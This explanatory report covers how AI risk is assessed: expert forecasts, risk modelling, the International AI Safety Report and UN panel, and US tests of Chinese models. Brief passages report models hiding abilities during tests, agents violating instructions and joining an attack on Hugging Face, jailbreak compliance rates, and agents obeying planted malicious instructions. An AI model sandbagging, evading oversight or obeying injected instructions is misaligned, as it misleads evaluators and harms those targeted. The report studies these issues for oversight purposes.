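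The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest, though the experts had expected it to take five years.

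The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute, reports forecasts of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the slow end of the range that the UN panel reports. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

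Forecasters sometimes predict AI progress accurately. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that the government network also used, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. This error matters because cyberattacks are high in the Delphi ranking.

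In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's 2026 panel also answered a question close to the Delphi one. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, although combining medians this way is only approximate. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to catastrophe from one risk alone by 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

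Part of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The Delphi scale also covered harms such as a global loss of privacy, and an expert could reach $100 billion by adding up many small losses. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would reach $100 billion if AI caused nearly all of the losses. The rest may come from differences in who answered.

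It isn't clear whether expert estimates of risk are too high or too low overall. They would be too high if the surveys over-represent worried experts, but they could be too low if experts underestimate progress. In the institute's survey, the median expert estimated a 2% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Experts can worry about disaster and still expect AI to do more good than harm. The Delphi study asked only about harm, but 57.5% of the institute's experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

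Even a forecast that can be scored depends on the exact wording of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a question that asked what share of panellists would choose each of several scenarios, but the institute reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress may personally think slow progress is almost certain or almost impossible. The institute later corrected its report.

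### Breaking a harm into steps

A survey can produce a figure of 21% without showing the reasoning behind it. Quantitative risk modelling makes the reasoning explicit by dividing a harm into a chain of steps and estimating each one. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale, for nuclear accidents. It used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. It also used event trees, which start from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails.

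Suppose criminals use AI agents to attack a country's water suppliers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Best guess | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 10–40 |
| Chance that an attempt gets into the network | 10% | 5–20% |
| Chance that an intruder then reaches the pumps | 20% | 10–40% |
| Chance that staff can't regain control in time | 25% | 12.5–50% |
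| Damage from a successful attack | $40 million | $20–80 million |

Multiplying the best guesses gives

20 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × $40 million = $4 million a year

Using the lowest value for all five guesses gives $125,000 and using the highest gives $128 million, but all five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the result is then $0.85 million to $19 million, which is the best guess divided and multiplied by 2^√5, or about 4.7. The average is about $6.2 million, above the best guess, because doubling a loss adds more than halving it removes. If one very pessimistic expert supplied every number, the errors would be correlated, and the range could be almost as wide as the one between the two extremes.

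In the model, small gains for an attacker also compound. An AI system that made each of the three chances 1.5 times as high would make the expected damage 3.4 times as high. A single measurement would do little to reduce the uncertainty. Even a perfect test of the chance of getting into the network would shrink it only from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 4.

### What stands in the way

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but does not define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the problems, mainly for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. They fall into five groups:

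- The structure of the model. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and may fail in ways that nobody foresaw or that are hard to notice.
- Its scope. The range of possible harms is enormous, and modellers must choose which to cover and in how much detail.
- The evidence. Modellers have to combine test results, incidents and expert opinion, and experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated numbers.
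- Checking and updating. Catastrophes offer few precedents to compare a model with, and the abilities of AI systems change quickly.
- Institutions. Somebody has to build the models, check them and keep them up to date, and developers must disclose enough to make that possible.

Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches. The first is to write scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. The second is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, to help set risk thresholds. In the water example, a network could include the fact that intruders skilled enough to get in are also more likely to reach the pumps. A new test result would change every estimate that depended on it. But large networks need many numbers, most of which would have to come from experts. The Delphi method could be used to collect them, but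 they would then be subject to its selection effects.

Until regulators choose a method, each developer can use its own to meet the EU's request, and the results will be as hard to compare as the figures on research automation.

### What universities add

Universities have less at stake than companies and governments in the answers to some questions, such as who should be responsible for AI risks. University researchers could put that question to developers' staff, officials and independent critics in the same anonymous survey.

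The survey's independence has limits. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Academics were also the largest group on the panel, and the survey's list of who might be responsible had no category for universities or outside evaluators.

Universities also have more freedom to publish their evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic kept most of the records behind their automation figures private, but Saeri and colleagues released all their data. Anyone who distrusts the average severity scores can download the answers and rank the risks differently.

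## Two international scientific reports: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments have asked groups of scientists to review the published research on AI together and write a single account of it, as in the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN panel. Neither group tests models or can demand evidence from companies, so both rely on what developers, evaluators and academics choose to publish.

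### Who writes the reports, and under what rules?

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the Safety Report, according to the UK government's online notice about its advisers, *International AI Safety Report*. The chair makes the final decision on who writes the report, under the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*. The UN panel works under resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

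| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the governments at Bletchley: a shared scientific account of advanced AI, with no policy recommendations | From the General Assembly: a yearly summary of research that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it |
| Selection | The chair picks over 30 writers, and more than 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years |
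| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute where Bengio works | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Funding | Britain commissioned the report and provides staff | Existing UN resources, plus gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Conflicts of interest | The report lists contributors' affiliations | Members must declare their interests, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them |
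| Review | Outside specialists, then national nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society | The members' own meetings, with wider consultation to follow |
| Disagreement | The chair and secretariat seek consensus, and the chair has ultimate responsibility | Broad consensus, with no member expected to endorse every point |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
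| Timetable | May 2024 (interim), January 2025, February 2026 | July 2026, then May 2027 |

The scientists have full discretion over the text of both reports. The national nominees who advise on the Safety Report give only technical feedback, and UN panel members promise not to take instructions from any government.

Bengio can choose writers for the Safety Report based on their expertise, and nearly all of those with a listed employer work in North America or Europe. The UN has to balance regions and genders on its panel, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The members come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. This makes the panel more likely to notice, for example, that a fraud test designed around bank cards would miss scams on East African mobile-money platforms. But the panel has only 40 people to cover everything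 from crop forecasts to hacking, while the Safety Report has over 30 writers for a much narrower subject.

The Safety Report also went through more outside review. Eighteen companies commented on the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they also have an interest in milder wording, so it matters that the writers decide which comments to accept. The UN panel had little time for a similar review. It first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. According to the UN transcript of the launch, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the members had written the report in about a month and a half.

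Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the 2026 Safety Report. This overlap helps the two groups avoid duplicating work, but it makes any agreement between them weaker evidence that their conclusions are right.

### The evidence dilemma

The two reports describe the evidence dilemma slightly differently. The International AI Safety Report weighs the danger of entrenching ineffective measures against the danger of leaving society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more emphasis on timing, because the evidence may arrive only when it is too late to decide. The panel cites the Safety Report for the idea, so the two did not arrive at it independently.

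A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a technology has a probability p of being dangerous, in which case it will cause harm of 50 unless the government adopts a precaution. The precaution costs 10 and works fully if adopted now. After a year, the government would know for certain whether the technology was dangerous, but half the harm would be unavoidable. The expected costs are

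acting now = 10

waiting = p × (25 + 10)

Waiting has the lower expected loss if p is below 10/35, or about 29%. If the harm comes faster, so that 40 of the 50 is unavoidable after a year, the threshold falls to 20%.

Suppose the harm comes at the original speed, but the government can drop the precaution after a year if it proves unnecessary, having spent only 4. Acting now then costs 10p + 4(1 − p) on average, and waiting costs less only if p is below about 14%. A measure that is easy to reverse is therefore worth adopting on weaker evidence than one that officials or companies would defend long after it had proved useless, which is the point of the Safety Report's warning about entrenchment.

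Nobody knows p, and for a new technology scientists' estimates of it may differ by a factor of ten. At the launch of the UN report, Bengio said that AI progress might soon stall, continue at its present rate or speed up as AI does more of the research, and that governments should look for decisions that would be sound in all three cases. This is sensible advice, but governments can't follow it for every decision. For example, a country will regret not building a large testing institute if progress speeds up, but will have wasted part of the money if it builds one and progress stalls.

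### Why AI is hard to measure

The UN panel blames poor measurement for part of the dilemma. It says AI developers largely design their own tests, whereas independent bodies assess medicines and aircraft to a common standard. It concludes that without similar independent assessment of AI, the public largely depends on "developer goodwill".

Test results can also be misleading. If a model can really answer 40% of the questions in a test, but has memorised the answers to the 15% that leaked, it will score 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40, or 49%. Researchers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, but then fewer outsiders can find mistakes in the tests, like the wrong file name that governments discovered in a public set of hacking tasks.

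New tests do not stay hard for long either. Researchers wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam to be hard for general-purpose models, but the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. At that rate, it would reach 95% in less than two more years.

The panel also warns of models that recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability, which makes their scores too low. A government therefore can't correct for all these faults by lowering every score, because a model's mathematics score might be too high while its score on a biological weapons test is too low.

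Better tests would help only governments that have the staff to use them, and most don't. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. It suggests setting up national or regional safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators. Regional institutes look more realistic for small countries, which would struggle to hire enough specialists on their own.

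The panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and hopes for progress from practice environments, checks of models' internal activity, and monitoring after release.

### How the two reports treat benefits

Bengio and colleagues state that general-purpose AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education, but they do not try to measure how useful. They add that unmanaged risks could erode trust and slow adoption. Their report covers the harm an accident might cause at length, but includes very little on what people might lose through a delay.

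The UN panel has to assess opportunities as well. One of its best examples is a 2025 randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice, and those with a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse. The guided tutor reduced this problem. Measuring only practice would have shown a large benefit from a tool that seems to have harmed learning.

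Most of the panel's other examples rely on something easier to measure than the benefit itself. Over 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system, but this figure does not measure how many treatments they found sooner. The panel's summary also says that automated laboratories discover materials more than ten times as fast. The body of the report describes a tenfold increase in data, which is a weaker claim, since a laboratory with ten times the data may not make ten times as many discoveries. The slip is understandable in a report written in six weeks, but ministers are more likely to read the summary than the body.

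Economic forecasts vary even more. The panel cites a conservative estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, and other estimates that it will raise output by 5–7%. The panel attributes much of the difference to assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and what new kinds of work appear.

The panel does not calculate the net benefit of AI, which would be hard because the effects are measured in units as different as exam marks and deaths. Its main finding about benefits is that they depend on what surrounds the technology, such as clinics that can treat the patients an AI system identifies, or teachers who know how to use AI. A government could act on this finding without settling whether AI does more good than harm overall.

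### Young workers in America and Denmark

The panel compares American and Danish employment data to show why evidence from one country isn't enough. In the American data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI. The Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A government that saw only the American study might prepare for a crisis, while one that saw only the Danish study might do nothing. The American gap has since grown to 19%, according to an August 2026 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who also produced the original figure. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

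The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This is plausible, but comparing Denmark with the United States doesn't establish it, because the Danish finding covers workers of all ages. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 5% of all workers in the exposed occupations. A 15% fall in their employment would reduce total employment in those occupations by 0.75%, and a 19% fall would reduce it by 0.95%. A study of all ages could easily report either as almost no effect, even if employment fell as much among young Danes as among young Americans.

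To find out, statistics offices in both countries would have to study the same age group, occupations and dates. This would be an easy form of joint assessment, because no company would have to reveal secrets and each office could keep its own records. The panel recommends a related step, in which developers give national statisticians privacy-preserving data on how people use AI.

The panel notes that economic studies concentrate on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and that their findings may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. Even if results from two rich countries matched perfectly, they would leave most people out. Bengio said at the launch that the studies also take one or two years, so they describe the effects of older AI systems.

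### Where the United States stands

The 2026 Safety Report lists 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated advisers. The list includes China but not the United States, and the report does not explain why. The list begins with the word "including", so it may be incomplete, although its 32 names fit the report's description of "over 30". American institutions still took a large part in the work, with writers from Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reviewers from several American companies.

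The US government has openly opposed the UN panel, but it did not do so at first. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that, at the same meeting, the United States asked for a vote on a text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it. It could presumably have forced a vote on the AI panel too.

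In February 2026 it did ask for a vote, on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and urged it to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

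The vote did not stop the panel, and its members include two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. But they serve as individuals and cannot promise the panel any help from their government. This seriously limits the panel's ability to assess frontier AI, because American companies hold much of the computing power and the unpublished evidence.

### Is the UN panel independent?

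A week after the UN report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not shown how it guards against bias. They did not accuse anyone of bias. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism comes partly from a supporter of the idea.

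Tucker and colleagues make their strongest point about members' interests, recommending that the AI panel publish itemised declarations. The resolution requires members to disclose any conflicts of interest when nominated and afterwards, but the report contains no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues describe three existing models. The European Medicines Agency puts members' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel keeps the forms confidential but has a committee review them.

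A dispute over one member shows why publishing the declarations would help. Ukraine abstained in February over the expert nominated by Russia, saying he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. If his declaration were public, other governments could check what he had disclosed and judge whether he should stay out of certain discussions.

The panel names its donors but does not publish how much each gave or on what conditions. The Umeå researchers want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. They also want the panel to be more clearly separated from its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own policy aims. The panel's drafting staff already report to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters, which is a partial safeguard.

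Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of playing down disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreement. They slightly misquote the report as stating that no member endorses every point, when the report's wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". But they are right that readers can't tell which points were contested. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it, but the Umeå researchers found none in the report.

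One proposal is for the panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its discussions. This would help readers but might make members more cautious, since a scientist may not want to contradict her own government's position on the record. The panel could instead publish the competing arguments without names, as the organisers of a Delphi study do.

Another criticism is that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models but then relies on similar evidence itself. This is partly fair. A long passage on hacking abilities draws mainly on announcements by Anthropic, which built the model, and on an account by Mozilla, which used the model to find faults in its Firefox browser. The panel's figure for how quickly the software tasks AI can complete are getting longer is less open to this criticism, because it comes from METR, an outside evaluator.

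The complaint that the panel focuses on frontier AI and catastrophe at the expense of existing harms is less convincing. Its summary of the risks begins with sexual deepfakes, abuse images and harm to users' mental health, and two of its seven topic chapters cover human rights, democracy, culture and children. However, the panel does not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, and it could easily add a short account of its method.

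The panel does not seem to have replied publicly to the Umeå researchers. Some of the researchers' criticisms also apply to the Safety Report. Staff from the British government's AI institute help run the report's secretariat, even though the institute tests frontier models and has a stake in how people view such tests.

### Lessons from the climate panel

The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They also set the IPCC's rules in a plenary of all member states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN AI panel's founding resolution contains few such rules, so the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to devise their own.

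The resolution does not give governments any power to approve the text. Bengio said at the launch that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary had advised separating the scientific and political work. Scientists would establish the facts, and governments would discuss what they wanted in a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments still influence the panel indirectly. They appoint its members, decide when it reports, and can reconsider its mandate in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

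The one real advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government can't easily dismiss a summary after accepting every sentence of it. The United States, by contrast, never accepted any of the UN panel's report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the wording and approve the final report, in each case by a two-thirds majority if necessary, and the report could include notes of dissent. The UN did not include this in the resolution.

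The AI panel could still use a two-thirds rule among its members. Ressa described the published report as the minimum they all agreed on, and as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her claim is stronger than the report's disclaimer supports, but requiring complete agreement would give each member a veto. If each of 40 members had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound finding, a unanimity rule would block it 87% of the time, while a two-thirds rule would almost never block it.

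Requiring complete agreement also produces low estimates. If members' estimates of a risk ranged from 2% to 30% with an average of 12%, they could all agree that it was at least 2%. A minister who took 2% as the panel's best estimate would be too low by a factor of six compared with the average. Reporting the range and average, or how many members held each view, would be more useful.

At the launch, a journalist asked whether the IPCC had described climate change for decades without getting governments to act, and whether the AI panel would do the same. Bengio answered that scientists can join policy debates as individuals, as he and Ressa do. Speaking as individuals keeps their policy views out of the panel's text, but critics may still judge the report partly by what its best-known members say elsewhere.

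### Why have two reports?

In 2024, before the UN panel existed, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the University of Oxford argued that no single institution could carry out the whole international assessment of AI. They proposed that the UN lead a broad assessment that countries everywhere could regard as legitimate, while independent scientists did deeper technical work on advanced AI.

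The present arrangement is close to this. The two bodies' independence from each other has already proved useful, because American opposition to the UN panel does not prevent American researchers from working on the Safety Report. The Safety Report could continue if the General Assembly weakened or ended the panel in 2027, and the panel would survive if Britain lost interest in the Safety Report.

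The two groups have also begun to divide the subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the earlier edition had covered. The UN panel covers three of these but mentions copyright only in passing. Dividing the work this way can leave gaps, especially when one group drops a topic before the other has decided what to cover.

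Having two reports also takes more time from a limited number of experts, and a government can quote whichever report suits it. A single body would avoid these problems, but it would have to choose between a small specialist team and a membership that represents the world, and either choice would lose something important. Two reports therefore seem better on balance. They would be better still if separate authors answered a few questions, such as how fast AI is automating research, without seeing each other's drafts. The two reports are hardly independent checks on each other when the same person chairs one and co-chairs the other.

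### What the reports changed, and how fast they aged

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its scientific starting point was the UN panel's report, which governments had less than a week to read. For this meeting, the resolution provides for discussions and a summary by the co-chairs, not for making rules. Only the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is meant to lead to negotiations on "common understandings" about priorities.

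The panel's mandate also kept it from taking a position on a pressing question that week, whether an international body should examine models before release. In June, an American export-control order had forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. The United States lifted the order the day before the launch, where a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended such a body. Bengio replied that recommendations were not its role. Some governments might have stopped trusting the panel if it had taken sides, but the panel could have set out the evidence for and against such a body without recommending one.

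It is hard to identify a law or company decision that either report changed. Companies published more safety frameworks in 2025, and governments discussed AI more in 2026, but both might have happened anyway. Reports like these can also take effect slowly, by giving officials in many countries the same facts and vocabulary, so their results may not be clear within months.

The numbers went out of date much faster. In February, the International AI Safety Report stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By spring, METR had published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% reliability. If "reliably" also means 80% of the time, the figure had grown about sixfold. Even at one doubling every four months, that much growth would take over ten months, so the report's figure was probably already out of date when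 it was published.

The UN panel, whose data ran to May, reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had risen from 19% to 88%. On 12 June, before the panel published this figure, Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test because it had found errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). The rise was too large for the errors to account for it, but the exact figures needed a warning.

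The panel's general warnings lasted better. It wrote that AI agents were already violating instructions, that current oversight could not manage the risk of losing control of them, and that nobody had a good understanding of how groups of agents might behave. Less than two weeks later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish short briefs between annual reports, on subjects such as child safety and the environment. Its *Preliminary Report*, the web page that accompanies the document, gives May 2027 as the date when the next annual report will inform governments. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will by then be about three to six times what it was in July 2026. The panel could keep such figures in an online table with the date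 of each measurement, and use the annual report for findings likely to hold for a year.

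## The United States and China: assessment between rivals

The United States and China produce most of the world's notable AI models, and each wants to know how capable and how safe the other's are. So far they have mostly assessed each other's models separately. American officials test Chinese models that anyone can download, and Chinese developers publish comparisons of their models with American ones. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

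### American tests of Chinese models

The American tests come from the former AI safety institute, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until October 2026. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition.

| Published | Chinese model | Main comparisons | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
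| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with an American model from December 2025 |
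| July 2026, with the UK | Kimi K3 | The American models best at hacking | Well behind on hacking |

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much larger. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

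Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His department both runs the tests and promotes American AI, so Chinese readers have some reason to distrust the tests even if they are sound. The choice of tests can also favour one side. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its published findings include no similar count for misleading American ones.

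Some of the findings soon went out of date. Nine months after the DeepSeek evaluation, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. The model also refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused to develop working attacks on software when the testers stated no malicious purpose. Good safeguards are also less reassuring in an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can remove them.

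### Two months behind or eight?

CAISI (2026) estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag using a method from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability into a score on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

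By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. DeepSeek's comparison and CAISI's could both be honest. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. It was also well behind on a private set of abstract puzzles.

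CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, but DeepSeek can't check the private ones for mistakes. The same difficulty arises with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro match closed models released four to seven months earlier at hacking. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune the tests to get the best out of them.

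| Whose results | Model | What they cover | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |

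These figures compare public releases, so none of them measures how far China as a whole is behind. Either country may have better unreleased models. Suppose an American company finished the older model four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company finished the newer model one month before releasing it. If the releases were eight months apart, the Chinese company finished its model 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 months after the American company did.

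In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised a further doubt in a report with the Select Committee on China, which argues that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* explains that Chinese developers allegedly used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and trained their own models on them. If so, the lag measures how quickly Chinese developers can copy American models, and may not show how fast they could advance alone. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence.

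### What a wrong estimate can do

Suppose an American developer needs five months for safety checks but will delay a release only for as long as it expects to stay ahead. If its true lead is eight months but DeepSeek's figures convince it that the lead is two, it will cut the checks to two months unnecessarily. If its true lead is two months but it believes the lead is eight, it will finish the checks three months after a rival has released an equally capable model, and its delay will not have kept that capability out of the world.

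Defenders can make a similar mistake. A government that relied on the top of Britain's 2025 range might expect ten months between the first closed model with a new hacking ability and an open-weight model that matches it. If it planned to spend nine months repairing its hospitals' software, but the gap was really four to seven months, criminals could have the ability for two to five months before the repairs were complete.

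A country can also misjudge how careful its rival is. Overestimating the rival's carelessness gives it a reason to race harder, as in the *Strategic Preemption* model, while trusting the rival too much may leave it waiting for precautions that the rival never takes.

Quick tests can correct such mistakes. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the release shocked Silicon Valley and discredited the assumption that China was far behind. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a more precise comparison. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On the ExploitBench benchmark, it failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks,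 while the best models succeeded in 20 on average.

The joint test was useful but narrow. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came entirely from ExploitBench, which covers attacks on one piece of browser software. Each attempt at the network attack was limited to 100 million tokens, and a model that uses many tokens might have got further with a higher limit. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%.

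Even an accurate American test may not persuade people in China. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The report estimates that China is 3 to 12 months behind and recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese editors tell readers that the report reflects an adversarial way of thinking and does not represent objective fact. They would probably read an official 72-hour assessment in the same way. A test that Chinese scientists had helped to design would be harder to dismiss.

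The American government has also made its own work harder to trust. In June it reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Yet the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Publishing a rival's weaknesses while withholding reports on American models would make the public record one-sided, even if every published result were correct. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

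### The September dialogue

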